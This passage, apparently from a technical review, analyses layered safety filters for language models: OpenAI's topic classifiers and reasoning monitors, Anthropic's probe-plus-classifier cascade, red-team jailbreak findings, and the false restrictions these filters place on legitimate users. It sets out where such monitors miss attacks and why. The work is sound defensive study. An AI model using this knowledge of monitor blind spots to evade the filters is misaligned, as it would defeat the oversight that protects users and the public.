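The largest gain, 3.6 points, is over a router that probably sent every question to one model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. The router's accuracy is identical to that model's on all four benchmarks. RACER also uses more compute than ordinary routing. It saved at most 58.6% of the calls needed to run all seven models, so it ran at least 2.9 models per question on average. Hao and colleagues do not compare it with a single model that uses the same total compute.

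The final answer can be wrong even when the guarantee is met. The set may contain one correct model that the others outvote. If no model can answer, a set that contains the null model counts as a success, but the system abstains only when the set contains no real model. A set that contains both the null model and a real model can therefore count as a success even though the system gives a wrong answer.

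### The assumption that breaks

Both guarantees require the labelled queries and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. New queries drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. New topics, new kinds of attack or an update to one of the models can break it, and then neither guarantee holds. The tests in both papers used random splits, so they do not show how far the error rates would rise after such a change.

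A change in the mix of inputs can by itself push the violation rate over a limit. Suppose 95% of the messages a router sends to a cheap guard model are ordinary, with a violation rate of 0.5%, and 5% are disguised, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.975%, just within a limit of 1%. If disguised messages grow to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, although neither the router nor the guard model has changed. Even before the shift, the rate for disguised messages was ten times the limit, because the limit applied only to the overall rate.

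Recalibrating the threshold on recent labelled examples can restore the guarantee for similar traffic, but attackers may change their methods before the labels are ready.

### Specialists cannot all handle every input

A service with an unreliable router can fall back on its best general language model, which can attempt any request, but a specialist guard model may be useless outside its domain. Suppose harmful messages are spread evenly over five domains, and each specialist catches 90% in its own domain and none elsewhere. The best fixed specialist then has a recall of 18%, which almost any router would beat. A fairer baseline, chosen without looking at the test results, is a general guard model or all the specialists together.

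Shrinkage needs a different fallback for the same reason. Pulling an unsure router towards one specialist would leave the other domains uncovered. The builder could instead add a general guard model to the pool and shrink towards it, or run a fixed set of specialists when the router's probabilities are close together.

Routers' tendency to follow topic is less of a problem when they choose between specialists, because the topic is mostly what they need to recognize. Sensitivity to keywords still matters, because a few lines of code in a harmful medical request could send it to the cybersecurity specialist. The noise in the training labels is also different. A guard model usually gives the same input the same score on every run, but people and models can disagree about what is harmful. In the data that Bhatti and Vaddina used, the two judges agreed on only 82.8% of the answers.

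RACER's idea of choosing a set suits specialists well, but the builder should set the cutoff using only harmful messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, any specialist that returns "none" is right about the other 9,900, so a router could send all 100 harmful messages to the wrong specialists and still have an overall risk of only 1%. With the cutoff based on harmful messages, setting α to 5% would guarantee that, on average, no more than 5% of them miss every specialist that would have caught them, provided new harmful messages resemble the labelled ones.

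Like RouteGuard, the system should also flag a message if any chosen specialist flags it, instead of taking a majority vote. It should not treat the null model as a correct choice for a harmful message that every specialist would miss, because that would count letting the message through as a success. If the specialists together miss 8% of harmful messages, no router can bring the risk below 8% without escalating to another model or a human reviewer. Larger sets of specialists also produce more false alarms, which this guarantee does not limit, so the builder has to measure the false positive rate separately on harmless messages.

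## Reports from deployed safety systems

Companies that filter live traffic don't have the right answer for every input, as benchmarks do, so their documents combine test-set results with descriptions of what the system does to suspicious users. OpenAI's documents are useful here because its filter for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content is a cascade, and some of the documents include the recall of each stage.

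### A topic classifier in front of a reasoning monitor

OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a document on testing and safeguards, with an agent that browses the web and runs code. The card describes a two-tier filter around the agent. A fast topic classifier escalates text about biology to a slower reasoning monitor, which determines which category of biological threat the text falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The filter checks all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

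The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and the reasoning monitor 83.8%. If their errors are independent, the recall of the whole filter is 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%. Of 1,000 dangerous messages, the topic classifier would miss 40 and the monitor would miss about 156 of the 960 passed to it. OpenAI does not report the filter's combined recall.

The assumption of independence hardly matters in this case because the topic classifier misses so few messages. Joint recall would be 83.8% if the monitor would have missed all 40 of the messages that the classifier clears, and 79.8% if it would have caught them all.

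The 80.4% is a useful illustration of how the tiers combine but a poor estimate of the filter's real recall, mainly because the two figures behind it come from different kinds of input. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on text resembling ordinary traffic, so its 96.0% is the share of all biology content that it recognizes, most of which is presumably harmless. Its recall on dangerous content could be higher, since a request to modify a virus is plainly about biology, or lower, since people with dangerous requests have a reason to disguise them. The monitor's test set consisted of hard cases, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so its recall on more typical dangerous requests is probably above 83.8%. The topic classifier had presumably flagged those jailbreaks, since otherwise they would not have reached the monitor, so the test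 set may contain few of the attacks that the classifier would wrongly clear.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted that about a quarter of what it escalates has nothing to do with biology. This is a sensible choice for a first tier because the monitor can correct a wrong escalation but not a wrong clearance.

### From separate figures to a joint one

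OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity, around a model for programming. OpenAI's later card for the GPT-5.6 models reports the recall of the two tiers together:

| Filter | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor | Product of the two | Reported joint recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 96.0% | 83.8% | 80.4% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity prompts | over 90% | 77.8% | over 70.0% | – |
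| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity responses | over 90% | 88.8% | over 79.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6, biology | – | – | – | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | – | – | – | 80.6% |

The rise from 80.4% to 94.8% for biology doesn't measure how much the filter improved, because the test sets differ. The joint figures are more informative than the products because they come from running both tiers on the same examples. But they don't show which tier caused the misses, so an outsider can't tell whether a better topic classifier would help. They also come without a false positive rate.

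The GPT-5.6 figures do reveal something about errors that occur together. The filter checks both the user's prompt and the model's response, and OpenAI gives recall for each check as well as overall. The overall figures are higher than both of their components, so they can't be averages. They probably count a conversation as caught if either check flags it. On that reading, the formula for independent errors gives:

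| Domain | Prompt check | Response check | Either, if errors were independent | Either, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

In both domains, the filter misses about four times as many conversations as it would if its errors were independent. For cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the response catches only 0.8 percentage points more than checking the response alone. One would expect this when the same two models perform both checks. If the topic classifier doesn't recognize from the prompt that a conversation is about hacking, it may well not recognize it from the response either.

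If the filter misses, the main model may still refuse to give a harmful answer. On hard prompts from red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model behind ChatGPT agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without the filter's help. If the filter's true recall were 80.4% and its failures were independent of the model's, only about 2.4% of such prompts would get past both and receive an unsafe answer. But a jailbreak that fools the model may also fool the filter. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" these safeguards, but the card gives no measure of how well this works.

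Attackers who adapt to a filter can also do much better than a fixed test set suggests. OpenAI paid red-teamers to find harmful cybersecurity content that the reasoning monitor should have blocked. In 2,151 hours, they submitted 279 reports, of which expert reviewers confirmed 132 as misses. The campaign focused on the reasoning monitor, so it provides little evidence about what the topic classifier clears. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found "universal" cybersecurity jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards. It often developed them within hours, but it could see the monitor's reasoning and policy, which an ordinary attacker can't.

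### The design as of September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for both biology and cybersecurity, but the first tier now contains more than one kind of topic classifier. One kind reads the main model's internal activations, much like the probes used with Gemini, and the other is an updated version of the classifiers from earlier releases. A conversation flagged by any of these classifiers goes to the reasoning monitor, which OpenAI now calls a safety reasoner. It blocks responses that it puts in a high-risk category. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models of that generation, already had this arrangement.

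Escalating a conversation when any first-tier classifier flags it raises the cascade's maximum recall. If one classifier caught 96% of dangerous messages and another caught 90%, and their errors were independent, only 0.4% would get past both. The actual gain is probably smaller, since some messages will be hard for both. The safety reasoner would also have to check more harmless conversations.

In higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers can also pause an answer while the model is writing it. The safety reasoner then checks the content, and the answer either resumes or stops. If the reasoner corrects a false alarm from the classifiers, the result is a short delay instead of a refusal. OpenAI says the first tier forwards the content it flags, but does not mention the tier passing on its score.

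The Astra card also evaluates the two tiers together, on a mix of hard cases from real traffic, conversations that the company's investigators want the filter to catch, and synthetic examples. Four private red-teaming organizations, which received feedback on the blocking decisions at different stages, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is encouraging, but all these tests start from harms that someone has already found or thought of.

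### Predicting a user's age

A prediction about the user can affect every conversation that person has, while a topic classifier makes a new decision for each message. OpenAI applies more restrictive thresholds to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, in areas such as sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. For these users, Astra is also trained not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

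On OpenAI's tests of these rules, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. But the tests ran with the protections for teenagers already in place, so they measure how the model treats a user the system has correctly identified as a teenager. As in the stage-by-stage test of the crop-damage system, an error in the first stage, here age prediction, can't affect the score. The card's discussion of teenage users gives no error rate for age prediction in either direction.

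Even a fairly accurate predictor could wrongly restrict many adults. Suppose 100,000 of a service's million users are under 18 (the numbers are invented). If the predictor identifies 90% of them and wrongly restricts 5% of adults, it restricts 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. The other 10,000 teenagers get the adult thresholds.

Appeals mostly correct errors about adults. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT, it let adults who had been wrongly placed under the teenage rules restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie. A teenager wrongly given adult access has no comparable reason to report the error and may not know about it. A parent might notice, but only if they know which rules apply to the account. The number of successful appeals would therefore give a lower limit on how many adults the predictor misclassified,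 but almost no information about the teenagers it missed.

Lowering the predictor's threshold would apply the stricter rules to more of those teenagers, but also to more adults. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which probably varies by topic. An adult misclassified as under 18 may lose little from stricter rules about dangerous online challenges but more from stricter rules about sexual content. To use a different threshold for each topic, a system has to keep the predicted probability instead of storing only "adult" or "under 18".

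### Rerouting programmers on suspicion of hacking

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, its label for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI used the output of the two-tier filter to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models, track each account's risk over time, and select cases for investigation.

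The filter's precision suggests that many of these suspicions were wrong. On the hard test set, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses that the reasoning monitor flagged were high-risk. Precision in live use could be higher, because the test set deliberately included borderline cases that make false alarms more likely, or lower, because harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring system was likely to flag some important and valuable uses, and opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which security professionals can verify their identity to keep advanced capabilities.

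Routing by account can make such errors spread. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 says that the earlier system used "user-level signals" to identify suspicious usage before downgrading to a model below the High level. A programmer who tested their own company's defenses in the morning could therefore have received a weaker model for unrelated work that afternoon. Averaging over many messages makes the system less sensitive to a single mistaken flag, but it doesn't help people whose legitimate work looks suspicious every day.

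OpenAI stopped rerouting cybersecurity use to a less capable model with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The card's account of the change does not include how many people the old system had wrongly rerouted. Under the new system, classifiers blocked individual high-risk messages from business customers who were outside the trusted-access program and whose data OpenAI had agreed not to retain. Elsewhere, OpenAI monitored usage and acted against malicious users afterwards. Enough high-risk content on an account could also trigger human review.

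OpenAI has since changed the procedure again, and it now has several forms:

- With GPT-5.5, OpenAI could move a flagged account to stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, restrict access to advanced capabilities, or suspend the account.
- With GPT-5.6 in Codex, the user sees a notice that an additional safety check is running. They can wait, or choose to retry with the faster and less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI states that Codex will not silently switch models through this control.
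- Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can temporarily lose access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If they think this is a mistake, they can contact support to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

The notice makes errors easier to detect because users who see a message about a safety check know what to complain about. Without it, they may conclude from a weaker model's poor answer that the product is bad. The notice also lets users choose between a delay and a weaker model.

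Errors can still spread beyond the request that caused them. If an account has recently made many requests that look risky, OpenAI may run additional checks on everything it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Marking a response as bad doesn't remove these checks. If a business using the API hasn't given each user a separate identifier, one person's activity can cause the whole organization to lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that person, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says that legitimate security research "may occasionally be flagged" and that it expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it gives no figure.

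### Arabic posts and reviewers of the wrong dialect

Systems can also misroute posts to human specialists. A 2022 report by the consultancy BSR, commissioned by Meta, found that during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta may not have sent potentially violating Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. A router that treats Arabic as one category can identify the language correctly every time and still send a post in Palestinian Arabic to a reviewer who knows only Moroccan Arabic, so making the router more accurate at identifying languages would not fix this problem.

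BSR also found that Meta wrongly removed Arabic content at a higher rate than Hebrew content, and more often left violating Hebrew content up. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so Arabic posts had an automated route to review that Hebrew posts lacked. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier. The report doesn't isolate how many wrongful removals were due to dialect, since the classifier and Meta's policies could also have caused them.

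This report is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints, because BSR had access to Meta's internal data as well as the views of people affected. It could therefore look for both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. People whose posts Meta had removed could have told outsiders about over-enforcement, but the missing Hebrew classifier was much easier to find from inside the company.

### Why complaints can mislead

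The operators of these systems are likely to hear much more about wrongful restrictions than about dangerous content that gets through. A security researcher who loses access has a reason to contact support, and so does an adult who is mistaken for a teenager and restricted. Someone who gets dangerous instructions past a topic classifier will usually keep quiet about it, and other people harmed by those instructions may never learn that an AI system was involved.

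A company that relies on complaints to judge its filter can make the filter worse while its records improve. Suppose a filter handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It misses 20 of those and flags 500 harmless requests. A tenth of the people wrongly flagged complain, so the company receives 50 complaints a day. It then raises the threshold for flagging, which reduces the false alarms to 200 but doubles the misses to 40. Complaints fall to 20 a day, so the change looks like a success.

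Complaints are good evidence that misrouting happens, and they can show which groups it affects and how it harms them. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, even for false alarms, because the share of people who complain depends on whether they notice the error, how easy it is to report, and how much they lose. A new warning message could multiply complaints without any change in the error rate.

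Checking a random sample of cleared messages would avoid this bias, but the sample must be very large when harm is rare. Suppose a million messages include 100 dangerous ones, and a topic classifier clears 950,000 messages, including four of the dangerous ones. A random sample of 10,000 cleared messages has only about a 4% chance of including any of the four. If reviewers find none, the usual 95% upper confidence limit is still 285 misses, almost three times the total number of dangerous messages.

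Keeping the classifier's scores makes the search more efficient, even if no later stage uses them for its verdict. If three of the four missed messages are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold, checking 5,000 of those at random would find 0.75 missed messages on average, about 18 times as many as the larger random sample would find. Reviewers can then weight the results to estimate the total number of missed messages, if they also check some messages with lower scores. However, the company must store the scores and the messages, which it can't do for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

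Sampling near the threshold will find few confident misses, such as the attacks that GuardChain's second stage cleared with low scores. To find those, a company needs another reason to suspect a conversation. It could, for example, review the earlier conversations of an account known to be malicious. OpenAI includes conversations from its investigators in the test set for GPT-5.6, which should help cover misses found this way. The published recall still doesn't account for harmful conversations that neither the filter nor the investigators noticed.

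## Comparisons of passing scores forward with passing only decisions

In one version of Anthropic's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content, the first stage only decided which exchanges to escalate. In a later version, the first stage's score also counted towards the verdict. Attackers found fewer weaknesses per attempt in the later filter, but Anthropic had changed other parts of the system too. Some older studies of language processing changed less at a time. Passing probabilities forward raised the main performance measure by 0.2 to 2.4 points in one study and lowered it by 7 points in another.

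### Two versions of Anthropic's filter

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe both cascades. Each ends with a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to judge a response together with its prompt. In the earlier cascade, the first stage is another language model about a third of that size, and the second stage decides every escalated exchange alone. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations, and the verdict on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted sum of the two models' logits:

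$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2.0 (a probability of 0.88) and the classifier gives it −1.0 (0.27). These numbers are invented. The combined logit is 0.65, a probability of 0.66, so with a threshold of 0.5 the production rule flags an exchange that the classifier alone would allow. The probe's score can also cause a miss. If the probe's logit is −2.5, which might still be high enough to escalate, and the classifier's is 1.5, the combined logit is −0.70, and the exchange passes even though the classifier alone would have flagged it.

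| | Passes only the decision | Passes the score too |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model in attack tests | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| First stage | Small language model | Linear probe |
| Traffic escalated | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Refusal rate on live traffic | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.00878 | 0.00505 |
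| Computation, compared with an older filter | 27.8% | 3.5% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. Both campaigns used the same revised red-teaming protocol, which makes their results easier to compare. But the counts are too small to show an improvement, because at the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

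The production version also refuses more queries, about 500 per million instead of 360. A stricter filter should stop more attacks regardless of how it combines its scores. The probe may cause some of the extra refusals, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. Such a false alarm now triggers an extra check and also makes refusal more likely, because the probe has a 55% weight in the final score. The difference in refusals could also come from the traffic, since people may use Opus and Sonnet for different things.

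Score passing contributes little to the eightfold reduction in computation. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's computation, which leaves about 6.4 of the 27.8 percentage points for the second stage. A probe takes almost no computation, and reducing escalation from 10% to 5.5% would lower those 6.4 points to about 3.5, which is the production version's total. Combining two logits that the system has already computed takes two multiplications and an addition.

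The probe alone decides about 94.5% of the traffic, and score passing can't rescue an attack that it clears.

### The same classifiers with a combined score

Cunningham and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers. They set each model and each combination to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's logits let through substantially fewer attacks than either model alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller language model from the earlier cascade gave only a modest gain.

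This is probably because the probe's scores differ more from the Haiku classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the inputs in the same order. On the recorded attacks, the correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language-model classifiers. It compares scores rather than errors at a threshold, but the result fits the earlier examples in which a second model helped most when it was a different kind of model from the first.

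They chose each pair's weight by its test results, which gives combinations an unfair advantage over single models. The advantage is probably small, because they tuned only one number on thousands of exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Equal weights also make sense in theory. If two models' evidence is independent and their probabilities are well calibrated, adding their logits ranks inputs in the best possible order, for the same reason that a detector in a chain can multiply likelihood ratios.

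This test still doesn't compare the two kinds of cascade, because the single classifier judged every exchange. A cascade that passes only decisions would be a stronger baseline. Suppose the classifier alone refuses 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and the probe clears half of those before they reach the classifier. The cascade then refuses only 0.05%, so the builder can lower the classifier's threshold until refusals return to 0.1%, and the classifier will catch more of the attacks that reach it. A cascade that passes scores would have to outperform this one to show that the score itself helps.

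In a further test, Cunningham and colleagues escalated an exchange only when the probe's score was high enough, and then averaged the two logits. This let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone at about one-hundredth of the computation. The comparison was again with a single classifier. (The Gemini cascade, by contrast, leaves the verdict on every escalated input to the language model.)

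The missing comparison would need no new model runs, because the production system already computes both logits for every escalated exchange. Anthropic could use the recorded logits to calculate verdicts with and without the probe's contribution, set both rules to the same refusal rate, and see which does better on known attacks. New red-teaming would still be necessary to see how attackers adapt to each rule.

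### Keeping alternatives open in language pipelines

Researchers in language processing faced the same choice about twenty years ago. A typical pipeline first labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and then a parser uses those labels to work out which words depend on which. If the first stage passes on only its highest-scoring label for each word, the parser cannot try the second-best label when the first is wrong.

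Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed a solution in 2006 that needs no new kind of input for the later stages. *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models* (Bunescu, 2008) describes it as drawing random samples from each stage's possible outputs, based on the samples from the stage before, and taking a majority vote for the final answer. In an invented example, the first stage gives reading A a probability of 0.6 and reading B 0.4, and the second stage answers "yes" 40% of the time for A and always for B. If the first stage passes only A, the second stage's more likely answer is "no". With sampling, each run has a 64% chance of "yes", so a majority vote would give "yes" about 75% of the time with five samples and about 93% with 25.

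Bunescu notes that the method needs very few samples for yes-or-no tasks, which would include most safety verdicts. But every sample requires another run of the later stages. For a guard pipeline with few specialists, it would be simpler to run all the plausible ones and weight their scores exactly.

Bunescu's own method gives the parser a probability for each label, such as 0.7 and 0.3, where an ordinary parser receives a 1 for the top label and a 0 for every other. Soft routing weights several specialists in much the same way. The share of words that the parser attached correctly rose only from 88.51% to 88.70%. The first stage labelled 96.25% of words correctly, so it had little uncertainty to pass on.

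His second task, finding mentions of people in text, shows where the method helps more. Performance here is the area under the curve of precision against recall, out of 100:

| Information the later stage used | Top choice only | With probabilities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby words and their labels | 76.53 | 77.02 | 0.49 |
| The parser's output | 74.38 | 76.78 | 2.40 |
| Both | 77.02 | 77.96 | 0.94 |

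The parser makes many more errors than the labeller, so there is more reason for the later stage to discount the parser's output. But the combined row matters most to someone building the best system, and the gain in that row is under one point.

To save time, this version passed on only the probability of the top-ranked analysis and dropped the alternatives. The later stage could therefore give a doubtful analysis less weight, but couldn't replace it with a better one. A guard pipeline could do the same by sending the chosen specialist the router's confidence in its choice. This might help if the specialist learned to treat low confidence as a reason to escalate.

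*Joint Parsing and Semantic Role Labeling* (Sutton and McCallum, 2005) reported a clear failure of passing scores forward. The parser kept up to 500 possible analyses of each sentence, 176 on average. A second model labelled each analysis with who did what to whom, and the system chose the analysis with the highest product of the two models' probabilities. With the two models weighted equally, F1 was 56.9, down from 63.9 when the system used the parser's top choice. No other weighting did better than ignoring the second model's score.

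The second model gave bad analyses a high probability because they group many words into phrases that obviously play no part in the meaning, and the model could confidently label each of these phrases as irrelevant.

Specialist guard models could create the same problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a router assigns a probability of 0.55 to specialist A and 0.45 to specialist B. A assigns a probability of 0.60 to harm, while B assigns 0.99 to "none" because the message is outside its domain. The products are 0.33 for A's output and about 0.45 for B's. A system that chose the highest product would therefore clear the message based on the specialist less suited to judge it.

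Sutton and McCallum's lists did contain better analyses. Choosing in hindsight the one that gave the best final labels raised F1 to 74.2, although some of that gain must come from having so many candidates. A model trained to make the choice using information from both stages scored 63.6, slightly below the top-choice pipeline, but it was trained on less of the data to limit computation. The top-choice pipeline scored 61.3 when trained on the same smaller part, so learned score passing may have helped a little under equal conditions.

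### Running totals in face detection

A cascade can also carry its score from one stage to the next as a running total. In the face detector of Viola and Jones, each stage calculates a new score, makes its decision and discards the score. Bourdev and Brandt (2005), in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, replaced the separate stages with one long series of small tests. After *t* tests, the score of an image window *x* is

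$$s_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_j h_j(x)$$

where *hⱼ* is the result of test *j* and α*ⱼ* is its weight. The detector rejects the window as soon as the total falls below a cutoff θ*ₜ*.

Suppose a window scores +3, −0.5 and +2 in three rounds. A cascade of separate stages, each with a cutoff of 0, rejects it in the second round. A soft cascade adds the scores, giving totals of 3, 2.5 and 4.5, so the window survives. Another window scores +0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. It passes all three separate stages, but its total of 0.4 would fail a final cutoff of 2. With a running total, strong early evidence can outweigh one weak result, and a series of narrow passes does not count as a strong case.

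The cutoffs determine how much time the detector saves and how many faces it loses. In *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, Zhang and Viola base them on the full detector's final decisions. Their basic method runs every test on every training face, ignores the faces that the full detector rejects, and sets each θ*ₜ* to the lowest total among the rest. On the training data, stopping early then loses no face that the full detector would have found.

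A second version uses the fact that dozens of overlapping windows can match the same face, and only one has to survive for the face to be detected. At one setting, this reduced the average number of tests per window from 35.8 to 16.1, out of a possible 700. The pruned detector found 94.6% of the faces in a standard set of 125 photographs, with 51 false alarms.

These results show that a cascade with running totals can be fast and accurate, but they don't show how much the totals contribute. The Viola–Jones detector needed only about ten tests per window. Zhang and Viola caution that such comparisons are difficult because each group trained its detector on different data. Their most controlled experiment compared two ways of setting cutoffs on the same soft cascade, so both versions carried the score forward.

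A guard cascade could use this method of setting cutoffs even if it passes no score forward. The builder would run the strong model on all the labelled harmful inputs, and could then set the escalation cutoff just below the lowest first-stage score among those the model catches. On those labelled inputs, the cascade would catch everything the strong model catches. The guarantee would not cover new attacks, which might score lower, and a single example with an unusually low score could force the builder to escalate a large share of traffic.

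### A lung-scan detector that passes on uncertainty

*Propagating Uncertainty in Multi-Stage Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ozdemir, Woodward and Berlin, 2017) presents a two-stage detector that finds nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, in lung scans. The first network processes flat slices of the scan and marks suspicious areas. The second processes a small three-dimensional block around each area, so each network has information that the other lacks.

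To measure the first network's uncertainty, Ozdemir and colleagues ran it 50 times on each slice, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They gave the second network the average and spread of the 50 results for every point, along with the original image. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the image alone.

| Second network | Brier score (lower is better) |
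|---|---|
| Ordinary network, image only | 0.1045 |
| Bayesian network, image only | 0.1214 |
| Bayesian network, image and first-stage results | 0.1010 |
| Average of the two Bayesian networks | 0.0948 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a nodule and 0 otherwise (weighted here because nodules are rare). Passing on the first network's results reduced the score by 17% compared with the matching Bayesian network, but by only 3% compared with the ordinary network. The two Bayesian networks had comparable AUROC, so the ranking of suspicious areas barely changed. Most of the benefit therefore came from more reliable probabilities, which would matter more for a doctor deciding on treatment than for a filter that only applies a threshold.

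Averaging the two Bayesian networks gave the best Brier score and also improved the ranking. This gain resembles the one from combining Anthropic's probe and classifier, because the two networks' predictions were only weakly correlated (0.35). Ozdemir and colleagues chose the weight on separate validation data, which avoids the tuning problem in Anthropic's test.

The second network received both the prediction and its uncertainty, or neither, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Testing a version with only the average prediction would have shown this. The results also come from about a tenth of 888 patients and have no margins of error. The first network missed about 8% of the nodules, so the second never examined them, and the scores in the table leave them out.

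### Agents that inherit uncertain answers

AI agents work through many steps, and each step may treat an earlier guess as a fact. Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans that look equally good but lead to different next actions. Once it has picked a plan, the next action seems certain, but it still has one bit of uncertainty, all of it from the choice of plan.

*UProp* (2025) models each decision as depending on all the decisions before it, and samples alternative paths to separate inherited uncertainty from the uncertainty of the current step. The agent in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) states its confidence and a reason for it at every step, and keeps both in memory so that later steps can take past doubts into account. If its confidence is too low, it samples several alternatives and takes a vote weighted by confidence.

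Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, compare these two methods and two others with their own. In their tests, a first stage sees private evidence and forms a set of candidate answers. A second stage receives a handoff from the first, and then new evidence, but never the private evidence. In LProp, the handoff contains a probability for each candidate and a compressed version of the language model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates an adjustment ρ for each candidate. In its simplest form, the update is

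$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i\,e^{\rho_i}$$

If two answers start at 0.7 and 0.3, and their adjustments are −1 and +1, the new probabilities are about 0.24 and 0.76. If the first stage had passed on only its top answer as certain, the starting values would have been 1 and 0, and no adjustment could have raised the second answer's probability above 0. A real second stage could still reject the first stage's answer and start again from the new evidence, but it would then lose the information from the first stage's private evidence.

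Shi and colleagues froze the language model, Qwen3-8B, and varied the handoff. The full handoff produced the highest number of correct final answers on all four benchmarks, and it corrected more initial errors than passing probabilities alone or a 128-token text summary. This suggests that a bare score loses information useful for revising an answer. No control passed only the answer, so the experiment compares ways of passing uncertainty but does not measure what is lost by discarding it.

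LProp also had a higher F1 than the best of the four competing methods in every test, by 0.3 to 5.0 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.8 to 12.1 points with Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model. The smallest gain was on mathematics questions, where Qwen already scored about 89%. This matches Bunescu's finding that passing uncertainty forward helps more when the earlier stage makes more errors. But LProp also learns from labelled examples of each task, so this training may explain some of the advantage.

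The results for the method that relies on stated confidence show the risk of passing poor scores forward. With Mistral, its uncertainty scores had AUROCs of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.37 on three of the four benchmarks, below the chance level of 0.5. On those three, the agent was on average more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a later stage that trusted the scores would have done better without them.

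An accurate score can also mislead a later stage that misinterprets it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), points out that what an uncertainty signal is about and what it is used for can change as it moves between components. For example, the first tier of OpenAI's biology filter estimates whether a text is about biology. A score of 0.95 from that tier is no reason to think the text is dangerous, so averaging it with the reasoning monitor's judgment would make little sense. Anthropic can combine its probe and classifier scores in a weighted sum because both estimate whether an exchange is harmful.

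### What the studies hold fixed, and at what cost

Only a few of these comparisons keep the models the same and change just what one stage passes to the next:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Extra computation for passing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, two cascades | Type of second-stage model | Almost none |
| Cunningham and colleagues, combined logits | Both classifiers | Both run on every exchange |
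| Bunescu, parsing | Labeller and parser | Probabilities for many possible labels |
| Bunescu, mentions of people | Labeller and parser, with the final model retrained | Probabilities for the top analysis |
| Sutton and McCallum, product of probabilities | Both models | One run of the second model per analysis |
| Ozdemir and colleagues | Design of the second network, which they retrained | 50 runs of the first network |
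| Shi and colleagues, varied handoffs | Language model, with small networks trained for each handoff | Storing and updating internal states |

Only two comparisons in the table change the information passed between stages and hold everything else fixed. Bunescu's parsing test gained 0.19 points, and Sutton and McCallum's product of probabilities lost 7. Retraining the later stage is not necessarily a flaw, since a builder who adds a new input would normally retrain the model that uses it, but it makes the cause of any gain harder to identify.

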